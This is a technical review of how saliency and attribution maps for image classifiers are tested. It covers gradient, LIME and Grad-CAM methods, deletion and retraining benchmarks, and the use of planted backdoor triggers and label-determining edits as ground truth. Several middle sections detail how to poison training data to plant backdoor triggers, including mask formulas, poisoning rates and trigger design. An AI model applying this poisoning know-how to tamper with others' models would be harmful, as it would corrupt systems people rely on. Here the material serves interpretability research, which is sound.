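# Testing saliency maps against known ground truth in image classifiers

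## What saliency maps claim and why the claim is hard to check

A saliency map, or attribution map, assigns each pixel of an image a number for its importance to one output of an image classifier. People usually view it as a heatmap laid over the image. Engineers use these maps to find out why a network mislabelled a photograph, and researchers in medical imaging use them to see whether a network that classified a scan as showing a tumour responded to the tumour or to something else in the scan. The many procedures for computing the maps, called attribution methods, can give quite different results for the same image and network, and for an ordinary network nobody knows the correct map to compare them with. One way to test a method is to insert a feature at a known place in the image, make that feature determine the label, and check whether the map highlights it.

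### What the map explains

A classifier with $C$ classes turns an image into $C$ raw scores, the logits $S_1, \dots, S_C$. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_j \exp S_j}$$

With two classes and logits of 5 for "dog" and 2 for "cat", the probability of "dog" is about 95%. This probability depends only on the difference between the logits, so adding 3 to both leaves it unchanged.

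A saliency map explains one number, such as the logit or the probability, for one class and one image, and the choice of number affects what the map highlights. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the logit, because a class's probability can rise when only the other classes' scores fall. A map of the "dog" probability may therefore highlight pixels that lower the "cat" score but don't raise the "dog" score.

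### The main attribution methods

**Input gradient.** In a linear classifier, $S_c = w^\top I + b$, the size of each weight shows how strongly the score depends on that pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivative $w = \partial S_c / \partial I$ at $I_0$. Simonyan and colleagues compute this derivative with one backward pass through the network, take its absolute value, and keep the largest value across the three colour channels at each pixel. The resulting map measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the score.

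**SmoothGrad.** Gradient maps tend to look like scattered noise. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivative fluctuates sharply between images that look identical to a person, and so averaged the gradient maps $M_c$ of many noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)\big)$$

Noise of 10–20% of the pixel range worked well, and the maps hardly changed beyond about 50 copies. The paper conceded that the scattered pixels might accurately show how the network decides, in which case smoothing would hide that information.

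**Integrated gradients.** A gradient can also be zero at a pixel that matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero. Going from $x=0$ to $x=2$ raises $f$ from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at $x=2$ is zero because the function has gone flat. Their remedy is to add up gradients along the straight line from a reference image $x'$, usually a black one, to the actual image $x$:

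$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example this gives 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change. In general the values sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. However, a black pixel gets exactly zero against a black reference, even if it belongs to a black ball that the network recognised.

**Guided backpropagation** changes the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient at every ReLU whose input was negative. Guided backpropagation, described in *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), also blocks it wherever the gradient arriving from the layer above is negative, which removes the influence of units that lower the output. The resulting map is crisp but, as the paper points out, is no longer the gradient of any function.

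**Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM.** Convolutional networks build up a stack of feature maps, coarse grids that record where in the image each learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each map $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer by its average gradient, add them up and keep the positive part:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

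Here $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. For VGG-16 the grid has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. Grad-CAM separates classes. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, it highlights whichever animal the user asks about, while guided backpropagation produces nearly the same picture for both. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, with the guided backpropagation map.

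**Occlusion and feature ablation.** These methods run the network many times instead of computing gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A large drop marks the covered region as important. Feature ablation replaces any group of pixels, such as one segment of the image, with a fixed value and scores the group by how much the output falls.

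**LIME.** Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cuts the image into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), greys out random subsets of them, and runs the classifier $f$ on each altered image $z$. It then fits a linear model with few non-zero weights $w$ by minimising

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w\cdot z'\big)^2$$

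where $z'$ lists which superpixels remain and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to images close to the original. The weights are the map. The default in the authors' software is 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered images, according to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), which also objects that partly greyed-out images look like nothing in a normal photograph collection.

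**Attention rollout.** A vision transformer splits the image into patches, represents each patch as a vector called a token, and adds one extra token that it uses to predict the class. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) devised rollout for language models in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. Rollout averages each layer's attention heads into a matrix $W$, which records how much each token draws from every other. It then forms $0.5W + 0.5I$, to account for the connection that carries each token forward unchanged, and multiplies these matrices across all layers. The row for the class token then holds one number per patch. The calculation does not depend on the class, so rollout gives the same map for "cat" as for "dog". *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) also notes this limitation. Abnar and Zuidema urged caution because the method makes many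 simplifying assumptions.

### Comparing the map with a human outline

For years, papers usually supported a new method with a few convincing pictures. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a method for explaining models, and found that one in three offered only anecdotal evidence of this kind. Maps are hard to judge by eye because when one looks strange, the method may have failed or the network may really be doing something strange.

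Comparing a map with a box or outline that a person drew around the object, instead of judging it by eye, makes the check quantitative but leaves this ambiguity in place. For example, Selvaraju and colleagues kept the parts of each Grad-CAM map above 15% of its maximum, drew a box around the largest connected piece, and compared it with the boxes that come with ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Counting only the top prediction of the network, VGG-16, the Grad-CAM boxes were wrong for 56.5% of images, against 61.1% for boxes from gradient maps of the same network. Grad-CAM was therefore somewhat better at finding objects, but this comparison doesn't test whether VGG-16 relied on those objects.

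Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it labelled a picture "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Scoring saliency maps against an outline of the animal would give full marks to a map that traced the fur and fail one that correctly highlighted the snow.

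Milder versions of this occur in ordinary networks. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, some of the attribution fell on the leaf under it, which may well have helped the network. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) score maps against tumour masks and object boxes, but treat these annotations as a proxy because the evidence a network uses need not lie inside the annotated region. A map can therefore be faithful, meaning it reflects what the classifier uses, and still localise the object poorly. It can also localise the object well without being faithful.

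### Deleting pixels

The other common check does not rely on human judgment. In a deletion test, the evaluator replaces the pixels that the map ranks highest, a few at a time, and records how quickly the class probability falls. An insertion test starts from a blank image and puts the highest-ranked pixels back. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and a good map scores low on deletion and high on insertion. These scores are influential enough that *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method directly on them.

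The weakness of deletion tests is that an image with many pixels replaced looks unlike anything in the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect with a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. It classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels. Networks that they trained from scratch on such damaged images reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still there, and the original network failed largely because it had never seen such images. A deletion curve mixes errors caused by unfamiliar images with the loss of evidence that it should measure.

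The value that replaces deleted pixels also matters. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ranked more than 15 attribution methods by deletion score on over 2,000 ImageNet images, and the ranking changed substantially with that value. They proved that the problem exists even for a linear model. Setting pixel $i$ to zero removes $w_i x_i$ from the score, so the best pixel ranking for this deletion uses the product of weight and pixel value, which integrated gradients and occlusion compute. Adding random noise to the pixel changes the score in proportion to $w_i$ alone, so the best pixel ranking for this one uses the plain gradient.

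Insertion rankings were steadier in the same experiments, but that was because 80% of the insertion score accumulated while the images were still far from anything in the training data. Picard and colleagues found that none of the standard replacements they tried both removed information and kept the images realistic, but they improved the trade-off by computing a separate replacement image for each network.

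### A case from breast MRI

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show how this affects a practical comparison. They trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI volumes as no lesion, benign or malignant, and ran deletion and insertion tests on 116 held-out samples. They removed patches in four ways: by replacing them with a value darker than anything in the scans, a value brighter than anything in the scans, or the lowest intensity in the same scan, and by attention masking, which excludes the patch from the transformer's computation. The table gives the deletion scores (lower is better) for some of the methods. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM combine attention with class gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients.

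| Method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the protocol. The top-ranked method does change between protocols, and again when only the first 30% of deletions count, but the same two methods lead in every column and their confidence intervals overlap. The protocol has a more striking effect on how each method compares with random order. With black patches, HiResCAM does slightly worse than chance and no method does much better, whereas with attention masking every method clearly beats chance. An evaluator who had used only black patches could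 reasonably have concluded that none of these maps was useful.

Grad-CAM also benefited from knowing the class. Averaging its maps over all three classes, to put it on an equal footing with attention rollout, worsened its deletion score under attention masking from 0.336 to 0.475, behind rollout's 0.413. These results come from one task and one network with an accuracy of 0.57, so the methods may rank differently on other models. The sensitivity to the protocol is better supported, because Picard and colleagues also found it on ImageNet and in linear models.

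A deletion test sometimes fails to rank attribution methods. *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis* (2026) tested 30 images of mineral and fossil grains and could neither rank the methods nor show that any of them was equivalent to random ordering. With so few images, this result is weak evidence about the methods.

### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the mismatch by retraining. Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), deletes the top-ranked fraction of pixels from every training and test image, trains new networks from scratch on the altered images, and measures their accuracy. If the deleted pixels were the informative ones, accuracy should drop sharply. By this standard, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking.

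But the network being tested is no longer the one that the maps explained, as the authors acknowledge. They argue that a drop in accuracy still makes it very likely that the original network used the deleted pixels. The result is harder to interpret when accuracy does not drop. If two regions carry the same information, deleting the one that the original network used does not lower accuracy, because the new network can learn from the other. The new network may even pick up a new cue, since *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the missing pixels are themselves informative.

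The shape of the deleted area also distorts the score. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of deleting half of each image in a dataset of bird photographs, neither of which uses any knowledge of the network. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when they deleted scattered random pixels and 28% when they deleted a single randomly placed rectangle. Using a blurry map means deleting pixels in blobs, so blurry maps should score well whatever they show. In the 2026 version of the paper, blurring the maps with a Gaussian filter improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring a finished map cannot add information about the network, so the improvement must have another cause.

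### Two senses of "correct"

Saliency maps are hard to check partly because these tests do not all use the same kind of ground truth. Some test whether a map finds the features that determine the label in the data, while others test whether it finds the features a particular network uses. *GANMEX* (2020) applies this distinction to the two deletion tests, saying that deletion without retraining measures a particular network, while deletion with retraining (ROAR) is more of an indicator of the dataset's key features.

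Suppose every image of one class has two identical marks, one in each top corner, and a network has learned to use only the left one. A map that highlights only the left mark is faithful because it correctly shows what the network uses, even though it omits the other mark that identifies the class. Poolpol and colleagues could therefore defend testing maps on a mediocre classifier, because a faithful map should reflect even a poor decision process.

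Ground truth about the model is available when the model is simple enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and sparse logistic regressions on product reviews so that no prediction used more than ten words. LIME recovered over 90% of those words. A deep image classifier has millions of weights and no comparable list of the features behind each prediction.

A planted feature can supply the missing list by making the two senses refer to the same pixels. Suppose an experimenter stamps a small pattern onto some of the training images and gives all of those images the same label, whatever they show. The pattern now determines the label in the data. If the trained network switches to that label when the pattern appears and switches back when it disappears (a learned rule of this kind is a backdoor), then the network uses the pattern too, and both senses refer to one region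 at a known position. Whether the network uses the whole pattern needs checking every time, because it may learn to respond only to one corner, or to the sharp edge where the pattern meets the photograph. A map that highlighted only that part would be faithful but would miss most of the planted pixels.

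## Planting a backdoor trigger at a known place

The usual way to plant a decisive feature comes from computer security. An attacker who can tamper with training data can teach a classifier a hidden rule, such as "any road sign with this sticker is a speed limit", while it still classifies ordinary images correctly. In an early demonstration in 2017, Gu and colleagues put a small square in the corner of images of handwritten digits. The classifier then assigned more than 99% of the images with the square to the class the experimenters had chosen, according to *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020). In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) used this kind of attack to test saliency maps.

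### The procedure

The experimenter picks a trigger, such as a white square of 3 × 3 pixels, and a target class, such as "airplane". Two arrays of the same height and width as the image describe the trigger. The pattern $\Delta$ holds the trigger's pixel values, and the mask $M$ is 1 on the pixels that the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere. Stamping an image $x$ gives

$$x' = (1 - M)\cdot x + M\cdot\Delta$$

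with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. Where $M=1$ the first term vanishes and the trigger replaces the original pixel; where $M=0$ the pixel stays as it was. Values in between blend the two. The same mask later serves as the ground truth for scoring.

The experimenter stamps a random part of the training images and changes their labels from the true class $y$ to the target class $y_t$. Training then proceeds as usual, by minimising

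$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_b} L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \sum_{x\in D_s} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y_t\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $L$ is a loss that grows as the output departs from the label, $D_s$ contains the images chosen for stamping and $D_b$ the rest. The stamped images show cats, ships and frogs, and the trigger is the only thing that they share, so the easiest way to get their labels right is to detect the trigger.

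Ya, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, followed this procedure with a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10, which contains 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. They stamped 5% of the 50,000 training images, and training took about 40 minutes on one graphics card. They applied the stamp after data augmentation (random changes, such as flips and crops, that add variety), so flips did not move the square to the opposite corner. Another option is to train a finished network a little further on the poisoned data, which needs less computation for large image collections.

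Researchers still use planted triggers, and not only to test saliency maps. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) stamps 3 × 3 grids on 1% of CIFAR-10 images to test methods that trace a prediction to the training images responsible for it.

### Checking that the backdoor works

Before scoring any maps, the experimenter has to confirm that the network learned the rule. Clean accuracy is the share of unstamped test images that the network classifies correctly, and it should be close to that of a network without a backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of stamped test images that the network assigns to the target class:

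$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\#\{x : y \neq y_t \text{ and } f(x') = y_t\}}{\#\{x : y \neq y_t\}}$$

The condition $y \neq y_t$ excludes images that already belong to the target class. Without it, an accurate network that ignored the trigger would still score about 10% on ten equally common classes. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) includes this condition, but some definitions do not.

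Both numbers are necessary, since a network that classified every image as an airplane would have a perfect attack success rate. It also helps to run the stamped images through a network trained without the trigger. Yang and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, and the ordinary network assigned 0.8% of the stamped images to the target class. Their backdoored networks assigned 99.3% to 100% of them to that class, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.3% to about 93%.

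A high attack success rate is strong evidence because $x$ and $x'$ differ only inside the mask, so any change in the prediction comes from something inside it. If the rate is low, many stamped images have no known answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, also relabelled photographs that happened to contain an object such as a fork or a donut, and the resulting backdoors worked on only 31% to 43% of images. Lin and colleagues dealt with imperfect triggers by computing maps only for the stamped images that the network misclassified.

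### Choosing the trigger

Large triggers are easier to learn. Lin and colleagues used grey squares with sides of 20, 40 and 60 pixels on ImageNet photographs, which cover 0.8%, 3.2% and 7.2% of a 224 × 224 image. At random positions, the smallest square switched the prediction of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on 82% of images, and the largest did so on nearly all of them. But a large trigger hides more of the photograph, and the network can more easily rely on just one part of it. Very small triggers are a problem for Grad-CAM, because a 3 × 3 square is much smaller than a cell of the grid on which it computes its map. Ya and colleagues compared squares with sides of 3, 4 and 5 pixels and found that the ranking of attribution methods barely changed, although feature ablation and occlusion sometimes swapped places.

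**Position.** A network learns a trigger most easily when it is always in the same corner. Lin and colleagues' smallest trigger switched AlexNet's prediction on 99% of images when it was always in the corner and 82% when its position was random, though for ResNet-50 the difference was only one percentage point. Random positions avoid two problems with a fixed corner. An attribution method could score well by favouring that corner in every image. A corner square can also line up with the fixed windows used by occlusion and the blocks used by feature ablation, which is how Lin and colleagues explain why those methods score better there.

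If the trigger's position was fixed in training, it should stay fixed in the test. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) found that the attack success of a 3 × 3 trigger was sensitive to changes in its position and appearance. Vision transformers seem more tolerant of changes in position. *PASTA* (2026) reports that a trigger that always occupied one patch during training still works in neighbouring patches.

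**Colour and texture.** The trigger should stand out from what it covers, but its colour can also favour some attribution methods over others. For example, integrated gradients with a black reference image would assign no importance to a black trigger. A white square avoids this. However, the interior of a plain square looks like any other blank surface, such as an overcast sky, so the network may rely mostly on the outline. A textured patch also gives it something to detect in the middle. Casper and colleagues used small pictures, including a smiley, a clownfish and a strawberry, so that people could recognise them. They varied the colours and added noise to each copy, which makes exact pixel values an unreliable cue.

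**Target classes.** One trigger and one target class are enough for a basic test. Lin and colleagues also trained networks with eight triggers, each leading to its own class, so that the network had to tell the triggers apart instead of reacting to any pasted patch. This is harder to learn. When the eight triggers differed only in shape, AlexNet's attack success rate fell to 36% with triggers placed in the corner, and ResNet-50's clean accuracy was 62–72%, versus 76% for the original network.

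A trigger can also be made to work on only one kind of image. Casper and colleagues trained a network to classify a wallet with a green star as an orangutan. They also added the star to other images without changing their labels, so that the network would need both the wallet and the star. A faithful map should mark parts of both, so a mask that covers only the star is incomplete. A trigger that works on every image is better for testing maps.

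**Opacity.** Setting the mask to a value $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 makes the trigger translucent, which keeps the stamped image closer to an ordinary photograph. Networks learn even very faint triggers. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.3% at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 100% from $\alpha = 0.5$ upwards. More visible triggers were not easier for attribution methods to find in these experiments. They suggest this is because a network can learn an obvious trigger without adjusting its weights very finely, but they did not test this explanation.

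**Share of images poisoned.** Poisoning a small share of the training images can be enough to plant a backdoor. Yang and colleagues reached an attack success rate of 97.5% by poisoning 0.1% of CIFAR-10 (50 images), and 100% by poisoning 0.5%. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, the same shares gave 74.5% and 99.7%. Casper and colleagues stamped one image in 3,000 with patches of 64 × 64 pixels and got success rates of 92–98%. *SoK* (2023), a systematic study of trigger settings, reports that poisoning more images than necessary eventually lowers clean accuracy.

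Casper and colleagues blurred the edges of their patches so that the network would not learn to respond to the sharp border alone. With a blurred edge, $M$ falls gradually from 1 to 0, so the experimenter must decide where the ground-truth region ends.

### Why the trigger must be local

Security researchers have developed many triggers that change the entire image, for example by warping it slightly or adding faint noise. Casper and colleagues redrew whole photographs in the style of jaguar fur, elephant skin, jellybeans or wood grain, and these triggers had success rates from 82% to 100%. Whole-image backdoors work well, but they can't be used to score where a saliency map highlights. The mask for a style change is 1 everywhere, so every pixel counts as correct and a random map scores as well as a good one.

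Ya and colleagues also rule out "clean-label" backdoors, in which the experimenter stamps only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. If the target class is "airplane", for example, every image stamped with a white square also shows an airplane. The network may therefore use the wings as well as the square, and nobody knows how much it relies on each.

### Other patterns activate the same backdoor

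The main flaw in this method is trigger generalisation, in which a backdoored network responds to patterns that nobody planted. This happens often. The experimenter knows which pattern was in the training data, but the network may have learned a broader rule, so a saliency map that highlights something other than the stamped region could also be correct.

Ya and colleagues looked for such alternative triggers with Neural Cleanse, a search that other researchers had designed for detecting backdoors. It keeps the network fixed and adjusts a new mask $m'$ and pattern $t'$, starting from random values, to minimise

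$$\sum_x L\Big(f\big((1-m')\cdot x + m'\cdot t'\big),\,y_t\Big) + \lambda\,|m'|$$

The sum is small when the pattern makes the network classify clean images as the target class, and the term $\lambda|m'|$ penalises large patterns. Ya and colleagues ran the search 1,000 times per network and counted a pattern as effective if its loss was below 1.5 times that of the planted trigger. They compared positions using intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels two regions share divided by the number in at least one of them. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 backdoor, all 1,000 patterns were effective, but only 42% had an IoU above 0.3 with the planted square. Many lay far from it and had an even lower loss.

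The choice of trigger can change which attribution method looks best. In one example, Ya and colleagues applied three methods to the same network, using one image with the planted trigger and one with an alternative trigger. LIME ranked first with the planted trigger (IoU 1.00) and last with the alternative (0.13). Feature ablation went from last (0.42) to first (0.50), and the plain gradient was second both times (0.47 and 0.28). LIME's mean IoU was also higher for the triggers that the experimenters designed (0.88 to 1.00) than for six that the search produced (0.07 to 0.34).

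LIME's perfect score could still be correct despite these results, because an image with only the planted square in it contains no alternative trigger for LIME to miss. LIME also works with whole superpixels, which suit a compact square better than the irregular patterns a search can produce. The results do suggest that a ranking from one trigger may not hold for another.

It is also uncertain how many of these patterns are related to the backdoor. Gao and colleagues point out that even a clean network has "ghost" backdoors, patterns that push almost any image towards a certain class although nobody planted them. Ya and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these from patterns that depend on the planted backdoor. Later work makes it less likely that ghost backdoors explain the whole effect. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), Abad, Franch and colleagues argue mathematically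 that backdoor training unavoidably produces alternative triggers, and they found them for four types of trigger in two kinds of network. According to *Lilith* (2026), it is still poorly understood when a backdoor will respond to a different pattern. A deliberate search can find a thousand substitutes for a trigger, yet *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* found that simply moving or recolouring the trigger may disable it.

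### Training against alternative triggers

Ya and colleagues' remedy is the generalisation-limited backdoor watermark ("watermark" because developers also use backdoors to mark a network as their own). Before each pass through the training data, the program searches for an effective pattern that overlaps the planted trigger by at most 5% of the trigger's size. If the pattern is too large, too weak or too close to the planted trigger, the program adjusts the search and tries again. It then stamps the pattern on training images and trains the network to give those images their true labels. With $x''$ for an image that carries the alternative trigger, the loss for each image is

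$$L\big(f(x),y\big) + L\big(f(x'),y_t\big) + L\big(f(x''),y\big)$$

The first two terms keep the network accurate and preserve the backdoor, and the third weakens the network's response to the alternative. An earlier version penalised alternatives according to their distance from the planted trigger. It failed on CIFAR-10 because most of the patterns it found were too weak to be worth training against.

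The table compares ordinary and limited backdoors, using Neural Cleanse for the search. A pattern counts as overlapping if its IoU with the planted trigger is above 0.3 on CIFAR-10 or 0.18 on the traffic signs.

| | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, limited | Traffic signs, ordinary | Traffic signs, limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 91.7% | 78.3% | 97.6% | 93.9% |
| Attack success rate | 97.4% | 93.7% | 94.5% | 90.2% |
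| Effective patterns in 1,000 searches | 1,000 | 63 | 1,000 | 428 |
| Share of these that overlap the trigger | 42% | 100% | 87% | 100% |

Some of this improvement may come from differences in the search. Ya and colleagues tuned the search separately for each network, and the size penalty $\lambda$ was over 1,000 times stronger for the limited backdoors. A stronger penalty favours small patterns and makes effective ones harder to find, whatever the network has learned. With another search method, TABOR, the share of overlapping patterns on the traffic signs barely changed, from 83% to 85%, although the number of effective patterns fell from 638 to 100.

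The limited backdoor also lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13 percentage points. Ya and colleagues reply that nobody will deploy these networks, so only the attack success rate matters. That is reasonable for the ground truth, but the lower accuracy makes the tested network less like the ones people want to explain. The extra training made little difference to how the methods ranked on the planted trigger. LIME, occlusion and feature ablation came first, second and third on average with both kinds of backdoor.

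### When part of the trigger is enough

Suppose a network responds to only three of the nine pixels in a 3 × 3 trigger, and a map marks exactly those three. The map is correct, but its IoU with the full trigger is only 3/9, or 0.33. If the scoring rule requires nine marked pixels and the other six fall outside the square, the IoU drops to 3/15, or 0.20. Ya and colleagues raise this objection to the original test, but their own training does not solve the problem. The search rejects patterns that overlap the planted trigger by more than 5%, so the network is never trained to ignore a fragment of the trigger.

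Part of a trigger is sometimes enough to activate the backdoor. In an AlexNet example from Lin and colleagues, the saliency map covered nearly all of a small trigger. When they replaced the highlighted pixels with those of the original photograph, the few remaining trigger pixels still made the network choose the target class. Ya and colleagues' results also suggest this. In their traffic-sign network with a limited backdoor, a pattern with an IoU of only 0.35 with the planted trigger switched 94% of images, while the trigger itself switched 90%.

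An experimenter can test for this by restoring the trigger piece by piece. Let $S$ be 1 on the pixels to restore and 0 elsewhere. The partly restored image is

$$\hat x = (1-S)\cdot x' + S\cdot x$$

Yang and colleagues use this formula to score maps, with the map choosing the pixels. To test the trigger itself, the experimenter chooses them instead, for example one quarter of the trigger at a time. Watching only the predicted class would miss gradual changes, so it is better to follow the target-class logit $f_t$ on a scale that runs from 0 for the clean image to 1 for the fully stamped one:

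$$\frac{f_t(\hat x) - f_t(x)}{f_t(x') - f_t(x)}$$

If the logit is 2 for the clean image, 12 with the whole trigger and 11 after restoring the left half, the result is 0.9, meaning that the right half alone produces 90% of the effect. Because the restored pixels come from the real photograph, the test avoids the grey or black patches of an ordinary deletion test, although the network may not have seen half a trigger in training.

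The experimenter should restore each piece by itself and also restore everything except that piece. If either half of the trigger is sufficient, restoring just one half changes almost nothing, and an experimenter who ran only this test could wrongly conclude that neither half matters. Pasting a piece onto other photographs also tests whether it is sufficient. SentiNet, a backdoor defence described in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), does this with the regions that a saliency map highlights.

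If one part of the trigger accounts for nearly the whole effect, the experimenter can shrink the ground-truth mask to that part. If several parts are each sufficient, no smaller mask is clearly correct, and a map that marks any one of them could reasonably be counted as correct. The experimenter might fix this by retraining the network on images that contain fragments of the trigger but keep their true labels, much as Casper and colleagues added the green star to images other than wallets, and then repeating the test.

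## Planting objects, shapes and lesions that decide the label

A backdoored network still recognises cats and ships, so a stamped image contains evidence for two classes. The network may also respond to patterns that nobody planted. An experimenter can avoid part of this problem by building or editing the whole dataset so that only the planted feature predicts the label. High accuracy on new images then shows that the network uses that feature, much as a high attack success rate shows that a backdoored network uses its trigger.

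### Making the original content useless

If a cancer centre prints a small timestamp on its X-rays, a network trained to detect cancer might use the timestamp instead of the tissue. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* to motivate their design, which makes the original content uninformative before adding a new feature.

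With two classes, each image keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the opposite one. A classifier that ignores the added feature can then have an expected accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r,\,1-r)$$

The experimenter then edits each image according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to every image now labeled 1. A network whose accuracy is clearly above $p^*$ must be using the edit.

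Suppose the test set consists of 200 photographs of two similar species of tern, and a coin toss decides each label ($r = 0.5$). A network that looks only at the birds is guessing. The probability that it gets at least 190 right is

$$\sum_{n=190}^{200}\binom{200}{n}\,0.5^{200} \approx 1.5\times 10^{-44}$$

so a network with 95% accuracy is certainly using the watermark. The accuracy has to come from new images, because a large network can memorise random labels for the images it trained on.

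With $r = 0.8$, the same accuracy is weaker evidence that the network uses the watermark. A network could get 80% right from the birds alone. To reach 95%, it must also be right on at least three-quarters of the photographs whose labels were flipped, where the bird indicates the wrong answer. It must be using the watermark on those, but on the rest it could be using the bird, the watermark or both. With $r = 1$, accuracy can't show whether the network uses the watermark at all. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in an earlier dataset, whose creators had paired dogs and birds with different backgrounds and treated the background as the correct answer. A network trained on it was accurate with the background alone, the animal alone, or both.

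The absence of a feature can also be evidence. Suppose images of one class have a watermark along the top edge and images of the other class have it along the bottom. A network can solve this task by checking only the top. For an image with the watermark at the bottom, a correct map would then highlight the empty top edge. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a ground-truth mask that covers every place where an edit could appear, whatever the image's label.

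They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks with $r = 0.5$, each on two similar bird species and one of five edits: blurring the outer part of the photograph, darkening the centre, shifting the colours in a stripe, adding noise to a stripe, or adding a watermark. For the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, they measured what share of the map's total absolute value fell inside the mask, expecting nearly 100%. No method consistently came close. SHAP, which estimates each pixel's average contribution across many combinations of present and missing pixels, did best with an average of 69%. But the masks covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have scored about 40%. Maps were often better at finding a watermark than at marking the place where one was missing.

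A target of 100% is slightly stricter than the accuracy justifies, because accuracy depends on which class has the highest logit, whereas most of these maps explain the value of one logit. If the watermark moves the logit by 10 and the beak moves it by up to 1, the network classifies every image correctly, yet a faithful map would give the beak a small share. But the beak doesn't help predict random labels, so training shouldn't give it a large effect, and this is unlikely to explain much of the shortfall.

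Zhou and colleagues also calculated what share of the attribution the watermark should receive when the bird is informative too. They used the Shapley value, which averages a feature's contribution over the orders in which features can be added. With $r = 0.8$ and a perfect network, adding the watermark first raises accuracy from 50% to 100%. Adding it after the bird raises accuracy from at most 80% to 100%. The average gain is at least 35 of the 50 points, so the watermark should receive at least 70%. In general, the minimum share is $1.5 - r$. The share SHAP gave to watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as it should, but for the other edits even SHAP showed no such trend. The calculation divides up accuracy across a dataset, not the score for one image, so it is only a rough guide to what a single map should look like.

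### Pasting objects onto scenes

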